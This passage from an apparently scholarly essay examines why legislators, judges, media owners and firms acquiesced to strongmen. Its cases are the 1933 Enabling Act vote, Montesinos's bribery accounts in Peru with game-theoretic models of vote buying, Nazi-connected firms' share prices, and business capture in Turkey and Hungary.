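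The record from the time contradicts another explanation, that the deputies did not understand what they were voting for. Oskar Farny, a former Centre deputy, wrote on a denazification questionnaire after the war that nobody in 1933 knew which direction Hitler would take. But Hitler had told a court in 1930 that his party would take power legally, and he was open about wanting to overthrow the republic. In February 1933 Eugen Bolz, a Centre deputy and the prime minister of Württemberg, warned that the Nazis wanted a state that could do anything it liked. Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's chairman, warned of a dictatorship in the party bulletin the same month. A confidential memo for party officials mentioned what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and rumours that the Centre would be next.

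Ermakoff argues in Politika that people facing such high stakes look for information and find it harder to fool themselves about a choice they will have to answer for in public. He thinks deputies deceived themselves mostly after the vote, when they needed good reasons for what they had done.

This rules out Farny's excuse, but deputies who knew what Hitler wanted may still have misjudged what a no vote would lead to. According to Lernhelfer, they wrongly believed that by agreeing they would prevent something worse and keep some say in parliament. We can't tell from their February warnings about Hitler's aims whether they believed this in March.

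The remaining explanation is that the Centre's deputies half agreed with Hitler. On this view, they did not mind losing parliamentary democracy because they had never much liked it and preferred a hierarchical Catholic order. Ermakoff's evidence against this is how much the decision troubled them. On the morning of the vote Heinrich Brüning, who had been chancellor until 1932, told his colleagues that the bill was "the most monstrous thing" anyone had ever asked of a parliament. That afternoon Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, another former chancellor, said they were against it. Four days later Friedrich Dessauer wrote to Brüning that the decision had been one of the hardest of his life.

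People who welcome their own removal don't usually talk like this. But such doubts may have been less common than the evidence suggests, because deputies who were content with their votes had less reason to write about them.

### Not wanting to stand alone

No Centre deputy voted against the bill. Even Bolz voted yes, although he had refused his consent in the party group's trial vote shortly before. Ermakoff's own explanation centres on people like Bolz. In such a crisis, some politicians will resist whatever happens and some will defect as soon as it looks to their advantage, but most are undecided and try to do what their peers do because they are anxious not to be isolated. He calls this alignment, which he defines as "the act of making oneself indistinguishable from others" (quoted in *Non-action in times of catastrophe*). Kaas expressed this wish openly before the vote, when he told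 the party's deputies that nobody could take responsibility for voting individually, so the vote had to be "depersonalized".

Ermakoff describes three ways this can happen. In sequential alignment, a few people commit publicly, others follow, and the growing number brings in more. In what he calls local knowledge, a member sounds out the colleagues he knows before anyone has committed, and infers from them what the whole group will do. In tacit alignment, members all notice the same public event, such as a speech or a concession, and each works out, without consulting the others, how they are likely to react.

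Ermakoff's Politika essay describes a clear case of sequential alignment from the French Revolution. On the night of 4 August 1789, the National Assembly met to discuss a decree against peasant revolts. Two noblemen proposed abolishing feudal rights, but the nobles reacted angrily when other speakers denounced feudal abuses. Then the duc de Châtelet announced that he was giving up all feudal rights over his own lands. Other nobles at once began doing the same, the clergy gave up their tithes, and by half past two in the morning the legal basis of the old society was gone. Ermakoff points out that the nobles had been hesitating just before Châtelet spoke and that the joyful delirium contemporaries remembered came only afterwards, although later writers treated the night as an example of crowd psychology.

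The review of his book compares alignment to an assurance problem, in which each person would resist if enough others did, but nobody is sure that they will. Marin's rule for opposing a law, *q* × *D* > *c*, helps explain why the number of opponents matters so much. In a parliament, *q*, the chance that opposition works, depends on how many others vote no. Suppose that for some deputy the stake *D* is 10, the cost *c* is 2, and each colleague who also votes no adds 5 percentage points to *q*. With four such colleagues, *q* × *D* is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which only equals *c*. With five it is 2.5, so his threshold for voting no is five colleagues.

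### Ten deputies and one defection

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the mathematics of such thresholds in 1978, and the Politika essay refers to his model. A deputy's threshold is the number of colleagues he must expect to vote no before he will do so himself. If ten deputies have thresholds running from 0 to 9, the deputy with threshold 0 votes no regardless. His vote is enough for the deputy with threshold 1, their two votes are enough for the deputy with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have voted no.

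If the leader wins over the deputy whose threshold is 0, the deputy with threshold 1, who votes no only if at least one colleague does, votes yes too. The deputy with threshold 2 needs two colleagues to vote no, so he also votes yes, and so on until all ten have voted yes. Nine of them have the same opinions and the same courage as before, but anyone who saw only the result would probably conclude that the deputies were cowards or sympathisers.

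The size of the effect depends on which deputy the leader wins over. Winning over the deputy with threshold *k* leaves *k* no votes. If he has threshold 5, the five deputies with lower thresholds still vote no and the four with higher thresholds give way. If he has threshold 9, the other nine still vote no. The arithmetic is the same whether the leader uses an argument, a threat or a payment. The leader gains most by winning over his most determined opponent, who is presumably also the hardest to win over.

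A group can protect itself if more than one member is willing to oppose the leader first. Suppose each of ten members will oppose him once a certain number of others have, and those numbers are 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8. If the leader wins over one of the two members who need no one else to go first, he gains only that vote, because the other still opposes him and the remaining eight follow. Opponents therefore have a good reason to declare themselves early, even when others already have.

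A respected leader matters most when nobody is willing to go first. Suppose all ten deputies have a threshold of five, meaning each will vote yes only if he expects at least five others to. A unanimous yes and a unanimous no are then both stable, because each deputy votes the way he expects the others to vote, and we can't predict which will occur from their opinions of the bill. When the party chairman publicly says he will vote yes, each deputy learns the chairman's view and knows that the others have heard it too. He may like the bill no better than before, but he now expects to be alone if he opposes it. A chairman who announced that he would vote no could produce the opposite result in the same way.

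In the model, each deputy can see or infer what the others will do. If the ten instead vote at the same time without talking first, each has to guess, and a group that would have resisted together may give way because too many members guess wrong. Meeting beforehand reduces the guesswork but may not help the resisters. For example, Bolz learned from the Centre's trial vote that he was in the minority.

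Resistance can also stop spreading partway. If 80 members of the French parliament were prepared to vote no on their own, and the next most willing member would have joined only if 100 others did, the count would have stopped at 80, as it did at Vichy. This is weak support for the theory, because nobody measured French politicians' thresholds in 1940, and one can choose thresholds afterwards to fit any result.

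### What the critics dispute

In *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010), the sociologist Ari Adut notes that Ermakoff's theory is meant to cover any group, in or out of parliament, that faces possible persecution and has to decide whether to resist or abdicate. Two votes are a narrow basis for such a broad claim, and both were extreme cases, one held with paramilitaries at the door and the other after a military collapse. Most elected strongmen take a parliament's powers gradually, and a deputy voting on who appoints the electoral commission may not feel that his party's survival is at stake. He may follow his party out of habit, without the anguish that Ermakoff found in the Centre's papers.

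The book also omits a useful comparison from France. On 2 June 1958, with the army in Algeria in revolt, parliament gave Charles de Gaulle a mandate to replace the constitution. The Fourth Republic ended, but France remained a democracy. Ermakoff has since included the 1958 vote in a longer list of abdications in the Politika essay, along with the Spanish parliament's vote in 1976 to dismantle the dictatorship it belonged to. The longer list counters the complaint that the theory applies only to the worst moments of the century. But some deputies in 1958 may have voted yes simply because they trusted de Gaulle, and they may have been right to. A study of 1958 as detailed as those of 1933 and 1940 might show whether deputies were guided by their view of de Gaulle or by what their colleagues were doing.

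Adut also thinks Ermakoff gives too little weight to interests. He suggests that many at Vichy expected retaliation if they refused, and that others saw an opportunity for themselves in the new regime. Ermakoff's reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), accepts that a theory of decisions has to deal with motives. In his Politika essay, he argues that people with different motives can cast the same vote, and that alignment explains how the undecided come to join those who had their own reasons.

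This answer is reasonable, but it implies that the frightened and the ambitious matter more than they might seem to. They are the most likely to move first, and in the ten-deputy example a single early move changed every vote. A leader who can threaten or reward only a few members may therefore win the votes of the rest as well, and a historian who studied the rest would find little sign of threats or rewards.

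In *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010), the sociologist John R. Hall asks why the members aligned on voting yes, which may be the hardest question for the theory. The wish to stay together can't explain it, because the Social Democrats stayed together and voted no. In the Politika essay, Ermakoff says that a group under this kind of pressure can split, abdicate or resist. In his account of 1789, the turning point was a public statement made while others were hesitating.

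The answer is more definite for the Centre Party because we have Kaas's own remark, recorded in the diary notes of Clara Siebert, a Centre deputy, and reprinted by Morsey. Ermakoff reads it as a call for unity however the party voted. But in the German text, Kaas says that only a united vote could depersonalize *the acceptance* of the Enabling Act, and Ermakoff's English translation stops before those words. If Siebert's notes are accurate, Kaas already assumed the party would vote yes and was offering his colleagues a way to do so without any of them feeling personally responsible.

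## How many people must be bought, and what does it cost?

In the ten-deputy example, a leader who won over one well-chosen opponent got the other nine votes for free. A real leader seldom knows which opponent that is, so he has to buy more of them. Few leaders leave a record of what they paid, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, left an unusually full one. He demanded receipts from the legislators, judges and television owners he bribed, and filmed many of them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) collects the prices he paid from 1998 to 2000, when his main goal was to get Fujimori elected to a third term.

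### What Montesinos paid

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice without a party, during hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. He closed Congress in a 1992 self-coup, and elections resumed in 1995. By the late 1990s Peru again had opposition parties, courts and private television channels, and Montesinos paid people in all of them.

| Whom he paid | How many | Usual price per month | Total per month |
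|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | 17 of 69 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | A few dozen | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 (a guess) |
| Television owners | All five private broadcast channels and one of two cable services | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the larger channels | Over $3 million |

In 1995 a legislator was paid about $4,500 a month plus the same again for expenses, so a bribe of $20,000 was more than twice what the state gave him. Senior judges received bribes of two or three times their salary. The most popular station, Channel 4, received $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition legislators together.

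Montesinos negotiated the bribes. He told a crony that he had offered one congressman five thousand a month and agreed to twenty thousand when the man asked for it. One congresswoman held out for three weeks and got $50,000. Montesinos called her difficult and complained that her husband, a mayor, was always advising her. He also paid people who were already on his side, including six of Fujimori's legislators and a prime minister who confessed to receiving an extra $30,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori had to pay his allies because he had built his party from nothing. The payments to allies are in addition to the total for the opposition.

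The figures for judges are the weakest. The receipts add up to about $100,000 a month if each one records a monthly payment, which McMillan and Zoido assume but can't confirm. They raise the total to $250,000 by guessing what Montesinos paid another 26 judges whose prices nobody has found. The television total is also uncertain. McMillan and Zoido say Channel 5 received about as much as Channel 2, or $500,000 a month, which would bring the total for the three big channels to $2.5 million. But they also list a $9 million contract with Channel 5. If it ran for six months, as Channel 4's did, the three channels cost $3.5 million a month. On either figure, television cost at least eight times as much as the opposition legislators.

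Montesinos gave favours as well as cash. State advertising rose by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999, and media companies could work off their tax debts by running free government advertisements. Montesinos helped Channel 5 with a lawsuit, and one judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and his daughter's education in the United States. Nobody has estimated what these favours were worth, so we can't tell how they would change the comparison. Other payments may be missing, because Peru's Congress had released only a fraction of the more than 1,600 tapes it held when McMillan and Zoido wrote.

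Most of the money was public. Montesinos had the intelligence service's secret budget, and he also took cash from the interior ministry and the armed forces, a cut of state contracts, and contributions from partners in arms deals. His bookkeeper said he was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000. If she was right, payments to legislators, judges and broadcasters together took less than half of it.

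### Why legislators were cheap

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition legislators to join the party, which brought it to 63 seats. He paid five others to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. That left 52 opposition members he could still approach if someone asked for too much.

He had no such choice with television. If he had captured every popular channel but one, the last could still have shown the whole country what he was doing. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat build this point into their model of media capture. Each owner therefore had hold-up power, the ability to demand a high price because the buyer can't succeed without that person. A single legislator had none because he was not pivotal, meaning his decision alone didn't change the outcome.

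McMillan and Zoido explain the prices with a theory of wages. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, studied how a firm and its workers divide the proceeds when no contract binds either side. If a worker walks out, the firm bargains again with those who remain. In the simplest version, the firm and each worker split evenly what the two of them gain by agreeing. The theory fits bribes well because no court will enforce them.

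Suppose a leader needs one more vote, a majority is worth 12 to him, and a legislator gives up nothing by selling. If only one legislator is for sale, they split the 12 and the vote costs 6. Now suppose he bargains with two. If one of them walks out, he can still settle with the other and keep 6. If both sign at a price *w*, he keeps 12 − 2*w*. What he gains from the second signature has to equal what that legislator gains, so

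(12 − 2*w*) − 6 = *w*,

and *w* is 2. He pays 4 for two votes, which is less than he would have paid for one. With three legislators the price falls to 1 each and the bill to 3.

Next, suppose that silence on television is also worth 12 to the leader, but only if all three channels keep quiet. If one owner refuses, the other two channels' silence is worth nothing to him. So 12 − 3*w* = *w*, and each owner is paid 3. With three sellers and a prize of 12 in both cases, the owners collect 9 in total and the legislators 3.

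In general, if the leader needs *m* sellers and bargains with *k*, the sellers together collect *m*/(*k* + 1) of what the deal is worth to him. In Peru's Congress, where Montesinos needed ten votes and bought twelve, their share would be 10/13, or 77 percent. By this formula, the two spare votes alone would not have made legislators cheap. But the formula assumes that nobody can replace a legislator who walks out, and Montesinos had plenty of replacements. If all 69 opposition members had been bargaining with him, their share would have dropped to 10/70, or one seventh. So the number of people willing to sell probably did more to keep the price down than the number he bought.

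Another reason to buy more votes than a majority requires is to protect that majority from a rival buyer. In Groseclose and Snyder's *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), two sides bid for a legislature, and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. In a simple example, three legislators don't care about the bill, and a rival is prepared to spend 6 to defeat it. If the first buyer pays only two of them, the rival can win by luring away either one, so each needs 6 to stay loyal and the bill costs 12. If the first buyer pays all three, the rival has to lure away two, so paying each legislator 3 is enough to deter the rival, and the bill costs 9.

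In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for when a bare majority is cheapest was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder admitted the mistake in a reply the same year and fixed the result by adding an assumption. The mistake doesn't affect the example, but the example may not describe Peru. McMillan and Zoido cite the model to support their account of the spare votes, but they mention nobody bidding against Montesinos. He may just have wanted extra votes in case some legislators were absent or changed their minds.

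### Was television the strongest check?

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the prices that television was the strongest check on the Peruvian government. They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the prices. Citizens can bring down a government that breaks the rules, but they face an assurance problem, much as the ten deputies did. A broadcast helps because each viewer learns what the government did and knows that the others have too. When no bribed channel covered an opposition candidate's press conference, Montesinos remarked that "it never existed."

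They put the argument in symbols, with legislators left out for simplicity. Let *V*(*M*, *J*) be what control is worth to Montesinos. *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and *J* is the same for the judges. The two checks reinforce each other if

*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) + *V*(0, 1),

so that controlling both is worth more than the sum of controlling each alone. McMillan and Zoido claim something more specific. In their view *V*(1, 0) is above zero, *V*(1, 1) is higher still, and *V*(0, 1) is zero. For example, the media alone might be worth 8 to him, the media and the courts together 12, and the courts alone nothing. He would then pay up to 4 for the courts once he had the media, and not a cent before. A general at one of his meetings said much the same: without control of television, they could do nothing.

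Even in Peru, control of the courts was of some use on its own. Judges on the National Elections Board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitutional limit, and without their ruling there would have been no campaign for the television channels to cover in his favor. In 1997 a compliant judge also helped Montesinos take over the broadcaster Channel 2.

The prices can't settle the matter either. In the invented example, the majority and the channels' silence were each worth 12 to the leader, but he paid 3 for the majority and 9 for the silence. We can infer from a high price that the buyer valued the thing at least that much, but a low price may only mean that many people were selling. The owners' wealth could also have raised their price, since a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have tempted them, although their channels' heavy debts made them readier to deal.

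Fujimori had also used force to make some of the other gatekeepers cheaper to bribe before the record begins. He gained control of the judges by closing Congress in 1992. A 1995 reform then created "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73 percent of the judiciary. Montesinos had some power to steer sensitive cases to friendly judges in the lower courts, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three judges out of five. The $250,000 a month therefore bought judges, most of whom had no job security. Judges with life tenure might have cost him far more, or might have refused to sell. The ranking of prices is good evidence about Peru in those three years, but television may not be the most expensive gatekeeper everywhere.

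### An offer that hardly costs anything

Montesinos paid his legislators and judges every month. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that, in theory, an outsider can control a committee's vote for far less, at almost no cost, if he can offer more for a decisive vote than for any other.

Suppose three judges decide by majority whether to pass a measure, and each will lose 10 if it passes. The buyer offers each judge 11 for a yes vote that proves pivotal and 1 for a yes vote that doesn't. Here is what one judge gains or loses, depending on how her two colleagues vote.

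| Her colleagues | If she votes yes | If she votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | The measure fails and she is paid 1, so she gains 1 | The measure fails, 0 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | The measure passes and she is paid 11, so she gains 1 | The measure fails, 0 |
| Both vote yes | The measure passes and she is paid 1, so she loses 9 | The measure passes, so she loses 10 |

Each of the three judges is better off by 1 voting yes than voting no, whatever the other two do, so all three vote yes. No vote is pivotal, because the measure would still pass two to one if any one judge switched to no. The buyer pays 3 in total, and each judge ends up 9 worse off than if all three had refused.

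A judge deciding alone would have demanded more than 10. Three judges are cheaper to bribe than one because each has so little control over the result. Bribing them is worthwhile for the buyer if he values the measure at more than 3, even though the judges together lose 30 from it, not counting the bribes.

The trick depends on demanding assumptions. The buyer has to see how each judge voted, or he can't know which votes were pivotal. The judges have to trust his promises, including his promise to pay 11, which he never has to keep. If exactly two of them voted yes, both votes would be pivotal and he would owe 22, so they must believe he can afford that. The judges must also be unable to make a binding agreement. Merely promising each other to vote no wouldn't help, because each could gain 1 by breaking the promise.

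Dal Bó's 2004 draft covers cases where these conditions fail. If the votes are secret and the buyer can pay only according to the result, he has to compensate two of the three judges in full, which costs just over 20. Offering a fixed sum for a yes vote costs the same. If the measure needs a unanimous court, every yes vote is pivotal, so he must pay all three judges 11 each, for a total of 33. A strong party could protect legislators by fining members who break ranks, since a legislator would then lose money by taking the bribe.

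The draft also covers judges who care about how they vote as well as about the outcome. Suppose each of them suffers a loss of 4 in conscience or reputation from voting yes, whether or not the measure passes. The buyer must then offer 5 for an ordinary yes vote and 15 for a pivotal one, and his bill rises from 3 to 15. Publishing each member's vote can create this kind of loss, but it also lets the buyer see who was pivotal. Dal Bó therefore favours secret votes unless the public punishes individual members severely and can tell a good vote from a bad one.

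The Peruvian record appears to contain no offer of exactly this kind, but *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses a looser version. A witness's testimony suggests that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believes this expects that holding out will change nothing, so he will accept a smaller bribe. Marin is in the same position when she expects to lose seven to two. Her chance *q* of stopping the law is close to zero, so a small favour is enough to win her vote. A buyer can lower *q* just by spreading a rumour that her colleagues have sold their votes.

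### Keeping promises that no court would enforce

The judges in Dal Bó's model trust the buyer, but the people Montesinos bribed had little reason to trust a secret-police chief who ran death squads. Neither side could enforce the contracts in court, because Peruvian law voids agreements against the public interest and makes criminal conspiracy an offence. Montesinos therefore had to design bargains that both sides would want to keep.

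Paying by the month helped keep people to the deal, because anyone who broke it lost all later payments. His contract with Channel 2 also protected both sides. At the start of each month he would pay $500,000, and the channel would give him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, rising to 5 percent after a week. In return he could review every news programme before it aired, and the channel could broadcast nothing about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. He held the only copy of the contract, which identified him only as "the Contractor".

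The legislators who switched sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a promise on their honour to take instructions from the bearer of the document. Montesinos could have ruined any of them by releasing these papers or the tapes. But the tapes incriminated him too, so he could use them only if the regime was already collapsing. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who couldn't fire a man with that much evidence.

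He checked that people were doing what he paid for. His staff tapped the phones of enemies and allies, and monitored the news around the clock to measure how much time each channel gave to each side. McMillan and Zoido think he may have let people haggle because someone making a good profit wants the arrangement to continue. He also talked constantly about friendship and teamwork. A newspaper executive who had taken $1 million from him replied that he was committed out of friendship and that money had nothing to do with it.

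Montesinos said he avoided violence against prominent people because it would do more harm than good. When a subordinate proposed death threats against a television owner, he called the idea madness. McMillan and Zoido doubt his claim because of the death squads, but they point out that the squads mostly targeted peasants and students. Threatening one rich man might have made others afraid to deal with Montesinos.

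### The owners who refused

The television owner was Baruch Ivcher, the majority shareholder in Channel 2. The channel had supported the government, but in 1997 it reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income was far above his salary. The interior ministry stripped Ivcher, an Israeli by birth, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, and a judge gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders beholden to Montesinos. They later signed the contract for $500,000 a month. Ivcher said afterwards that six months before he lost his citizenship, he had been offered $19 million for a government veto over the news and had turned it down, but he is the only source for the offer.

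Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, explain how this kind of punishment can keep a ruler in power even if nearly everyone would be better off without him. His subjects could remove him if they cooperated, so he threatens to punish anyone who proposes removing him and to share the proceeds with those whose help the proposer would need.

Suppose two groups each pay the ruler 4 a year in tax, and he falls only if both turn against him. If group A proposes a revolt, he will promise group B 5 out of an extra 10 he takes from A. B would accept, because it would end the year 1 ahead after paying its own tax, compared with 0 if it joined the revolt. A expects this and keeps quiet, so both go on paying 4. As in Dal Bó's example, the ruler never has to keep his promise. The promise works less well on people who look ahead, because over two years B would receive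 5 once and pay 8 in tax, leaving it 3 worse off than if it had joined A.

Montesinos carried out such a threat against Ivcher, and the minority shareholders gained from it as group B does. In response, people demonstrated in Lima, Peru's bishops called Ivcher's loss of citizenship illegal, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took up the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from the court's jurisdiction. The other owners could see that refusing was dangerous, but also that Montesinos would pay a good deal to avoid another such backlash. McMillan and Zoido think this gave the owners bargaining power.

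The newspaper *El Comercio* also kept criticising the government, and Montesinos left it alone. One family had controlled it since 1898, its finances were sound, and the owners may have valued their reputation more than any sum he could offer. But he may never have made a serious offer. On one tape he dismisses the paper because it printed only 80,000 copies, and says he worries instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people. The one private channel he didn't buy was Channel N, a small cable station that *El Comercio* owned and that had only tens of thousands of subscribers.

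On 14 September 2000, at a press conference in a Lima hotel, opposition politicians played a videotape of Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned that if he fell, they would fall with him. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who couldn't afford cable. The bribed channels then broadcast it too. They had been paid to keep quiet, but their silence was worth little once so many people had seen the tape or heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

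One small station was enough to start the collapse, as the hold-up argument predicts, but the government was already weak. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 percent a year since 1998, and the blatant rigging of the May 2000 presidential election had brought protesters into the streets. Peruvians had read accusations of corruption for years, and Montesinos had always been able to deny them, but a film of him handing over the money was harder to deny.

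In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents and manipulate the vote. The transcripts appeared on the internet because Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television. Thousands of people demonstrated, and he waited until they went home.

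## Why do business leaders and large firms give way?

Montesinos paid Peru's television owners so much because any one of them could have exposed him. Few other companies have that kind of leverage. If a builder refuses to work with a strongman, another builder gets the contract. Unlike bribed judges, some business owners want the leader to win anyway.

An owner may support an elected strongman in the hope of contracts and licences, out of fear of tax inspections, or because she prefers him to the left. A donation looks the same in each case, but the owner's other behaviour should differ. Hope of favours should be strongest in firms whose profits depend on the state. A frightened firm should go quiet after a threat and speak up again once the threat has gone. An owner who prefers the leader should support him even when he is out of office and can't reward or punish anyone.

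### What a tie to the Nazis was worth

The best measurement of the gain comes from Germany. Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), collected monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange from April 1932 to May 1933. They identified businessmen and firms that had given money to the Nazi party, Hitler or Göring, or had helped them politically, for instance by signing a petition asking Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. They then looked up these men in a 1932 business directory and counted a firm as connected if one of them managed it or sat on its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. About one in seven firms, 115 in all, were connected. Most were large, and together they made up more than half of the market's value.

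Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, shares in firms connected to the Nazis rose by about 7 percent, while other shares hardly moved. After allowing for differences such as size and dividends, Ferguson and Voth estimate the advantage at 5 to 8 percent. The two groups had performed almost alike over the previous two months. Connected shares had also done well in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis won 37 percent of the vote and negotiated for a place in government, but they lost about half of that gain after the talks failed. The monthly figures for 1932 are statistically weak, but they are consistent with investors betting on Hitler's chances.

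On 20 February 1933, three weeks after Hitler took office, Göring invited industrialists and bankers to his residence in Berlin. Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Göring asked for money for the March election and said that election would surely be the last for ten years, probably for a hundred. His guests set up a fund of three million Reichsmarks. The chemical company IG Farben apparently gave the most, 400,000. Ferguson and Voth estimate that its connection to the Nazis had added 86 million to its market value by March, more than two hundred times what it gave.

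So investors expected the new government to favor firms connected to it. But that doesn't prove that business brought Hitler to power. Most of the gain came after Hindenburg had appointed him, and it measures what a connection was worth under a Nazi chancellor, whether or not the firm had helped put him there. For 23 of the connected firms, the only known tie was the February meeting. Leaving them out lowers the estimate only slightly, which suggests that late supporters gained about as much as early ones.

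The coding also makes business support look broader than it was. A firm counted as connected if one member of its supervisory board had Nazi ties, and the same man could sit on several boards. The historian Henry Turner found that few large corporations gave the Nazis much before 1933, that the party mostly financed itself, and that donors spread their money among several right-wing parties as a hedge. Some businessmen did more, such as the banker Kurt von Schröder, who lent his house in Cologne for a meeting between Papen and Hitler on 4 January 1933. If such men influenced Hitler's appointment, they did so through Papen and Hindenburg, and we can't tell from share prices how much they mattered.

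Ferguson and Voth also found evidence about firms' motives. Firms that could supply weapons were much more likely to have Nazi connections, as one would expect if they hoped for orders. So were firms from regions where the Communists had polled well in November 1932, which suggests their owners feared the left. Regions where the Nazis had polled well had fewer connected firms, so owners were not just following local opinion. But about three quarters of the variation remained unexplained, and they attributed it to factors such as personal acquaintance, family history and ideology.

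### Tax inspectors and public contracts

A government can usually frighten a company without breaking the law. Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky (2025) explain in *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* that tax audits suit this purpose because the criteria for choosing whom to audit are technical and opaque, so officials can deny any political motive. An audit also hurts the company's share price and reputation, even if it finds nothing.

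During the Gezi Park protests of 2013, Erdoğan accused an Istanbul hotel of harbouring protesters. The hotel belonged to Koç Holding, Turkey's largest conglomerate. Soon afterwards, treasury agents raided several Koç companies, and newspapers friendly to Erdoğan reported that the group was going bankrupt and that members of the Koç family were preparing for prison. The investigation lasted eighteen months and ended in a settlement.

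The timing makes a political motive likely, but such cases are often hard to judge because a company that a government has reason to punish may also have broken the law. The Turkish businessman Cem Uzan founded a party that won about 7 percent of the vote in 2002, and two years later a state fund took over his assets. He says the seizure was political, but courts in Turkey, Britain and the United States have ruled against him in fraud cases. The seizure could have been political even if he committed fraud, if the government overlooked similar offences by its friends, as Putin did with the oligarchs who stayed out of politics.

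A leader can use public contracts to create new companies as well as to reward existing ones. Suppose a builder gets 80 percent of his revenue from the state and an exporter gets 10 percent. Losing every public contract would ruin the builder but only give the exporter a bad year. The builder therefore has a strong reason to spend some of his profits on keeping the leader in office. He is also a more reliable supporter than an old company that the leader has frightened into silence, since that company would be glad to see the leader go.

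In Hungary, the best-known contractor of this kind is Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter and childhood friend of Orbán's who became the country's richest man. He rose further after an earlier favourite fell out with Orbán. Sinanoglu and colleagues describe how Orbán steered public tenders in construction and tourism to his supporters and gave a friendly company a monopoly in tobacco. Orbán also capped staple food prices and tried to use taxes to push foreign supermarket chains out of the country, which would leave more of the market to his allies. Voters liked these measures, so the government could hurt some owners and help others while appearing to side with consumers.

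Turkey's government revised its procurement law more than 150 times, mostly to add exceptions that let it choose its contractors. Firms with political connections used the exceptions to win work on public housing and large infrastructure, including a new airport for Istanbul. By 2018, according to the World Bank, five of the ten companies that received the most public contracts worldwide were Turkish builders. The political scientists Berk Esen and Sebnem Gumuscu argue that Erdoğan's party built a loyal business class this way, by rewarding its friends and punishing others.

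The case of Özak Global, a construction company, shows what leaders and firms can offer each other. The company's head often hosted Erdoğan at its five-star resort in Antalya and publicly supported the 2017 referendum that gave the president much greater powers. According to Sinanoglu and colleagues, a ministry then bypassed environmental rules and court injunctions to secure the company's head a billion-dollar property deal in Istanbul. The deal is far larger than anything in Montesinos's accounts, and the government didn't have to pay any cash.

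### When owners simply prefer the leader

Many business leaders have supported authoritarian governments because they liked their policies. *Enemy of the (democratic) state* (Katic and Mizruchi, 2025) gives several examples. Coffee and fruit companies in Central America frequently backed military dictatorships that kept wages low and prevented workers from forming unions. Leaders of large companies appear to have strongly supported the 1973 coup against Chile's elected socialist government. In the United States, many businesses supported Trump in 2024 because they expected him to remove regulations that Joe Biden had imposed.

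Companies also make money from a general tax cut or a ban on strikes, but they benefit whether or not they supported the leader, so hope of a reward for loyalty can't explain their support. If anything, a selfish owner would let others pay for the campaign and still enjoy the tax cut. Ferguson and Voth mention this temptation as a possible reason why the Nazis' business supporters came mostly from large firms, which gain enough from a change of policy to make paying for it worthwhile.

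Preference can also lead business to oppose an authoritarian party. Associations of German exporters have campaigned against the far-right Alternative for Germany because it supports trade barriers. The party has never governed Germany, so it can't yet punish the associations, and their behaviour today doesn't show whether they would still oppose it if it controlled the tax office.

### Is captured business or powerful business the greater danger?

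Sinanoglu and colleagues argue that the most direct threat to democracy is the state capturing business, more than business capturing the state. An opposition party needs money that the government can't cut off, and private companies can provide it. Mexican businesses supported the opposition National Action Party for two decades before it won the presidency in 2000. In Ukraine in 2004, companies paid for protesters' tents, heaters and food. Where the state controls credit and licences, it can cut off its opponents' money without arresting anyone. In Russia, business leaders did almost nothing when Putin jailed Khodorkovsky, although the same could have happened to them.

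Katic and Mizruchi worry about companies that are too powerful. They reason that a few very large firms can coordinate more easily than many small ones, and may want to limit the public's power to tax them or raise wages. To test this, they compared levels of democracy within 120 countries from 1988 to 2010. They measured economic concentration by the share of commercial bank assets that a country's three largest banks held, and democracy on a scale from −10 to 10.

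Democracy scores tended to fall after concentration rose. A 20-percentage-point increase in the three banks' share was associated with a score about 0.16 points lower the following year, after allowing for the country's previous score, literacy, income and other factors. The effect is small in any one year, but it can build up because each year's score affects the next. The evidence is fragile. When Katic and Mizruchi used manufacturing firms or two other measures of bank concentration, with far fewer observations, the relationship was still negative but not statistically significant. It became marginally significant only after they filled gaps in the data and dropped most of the controls.

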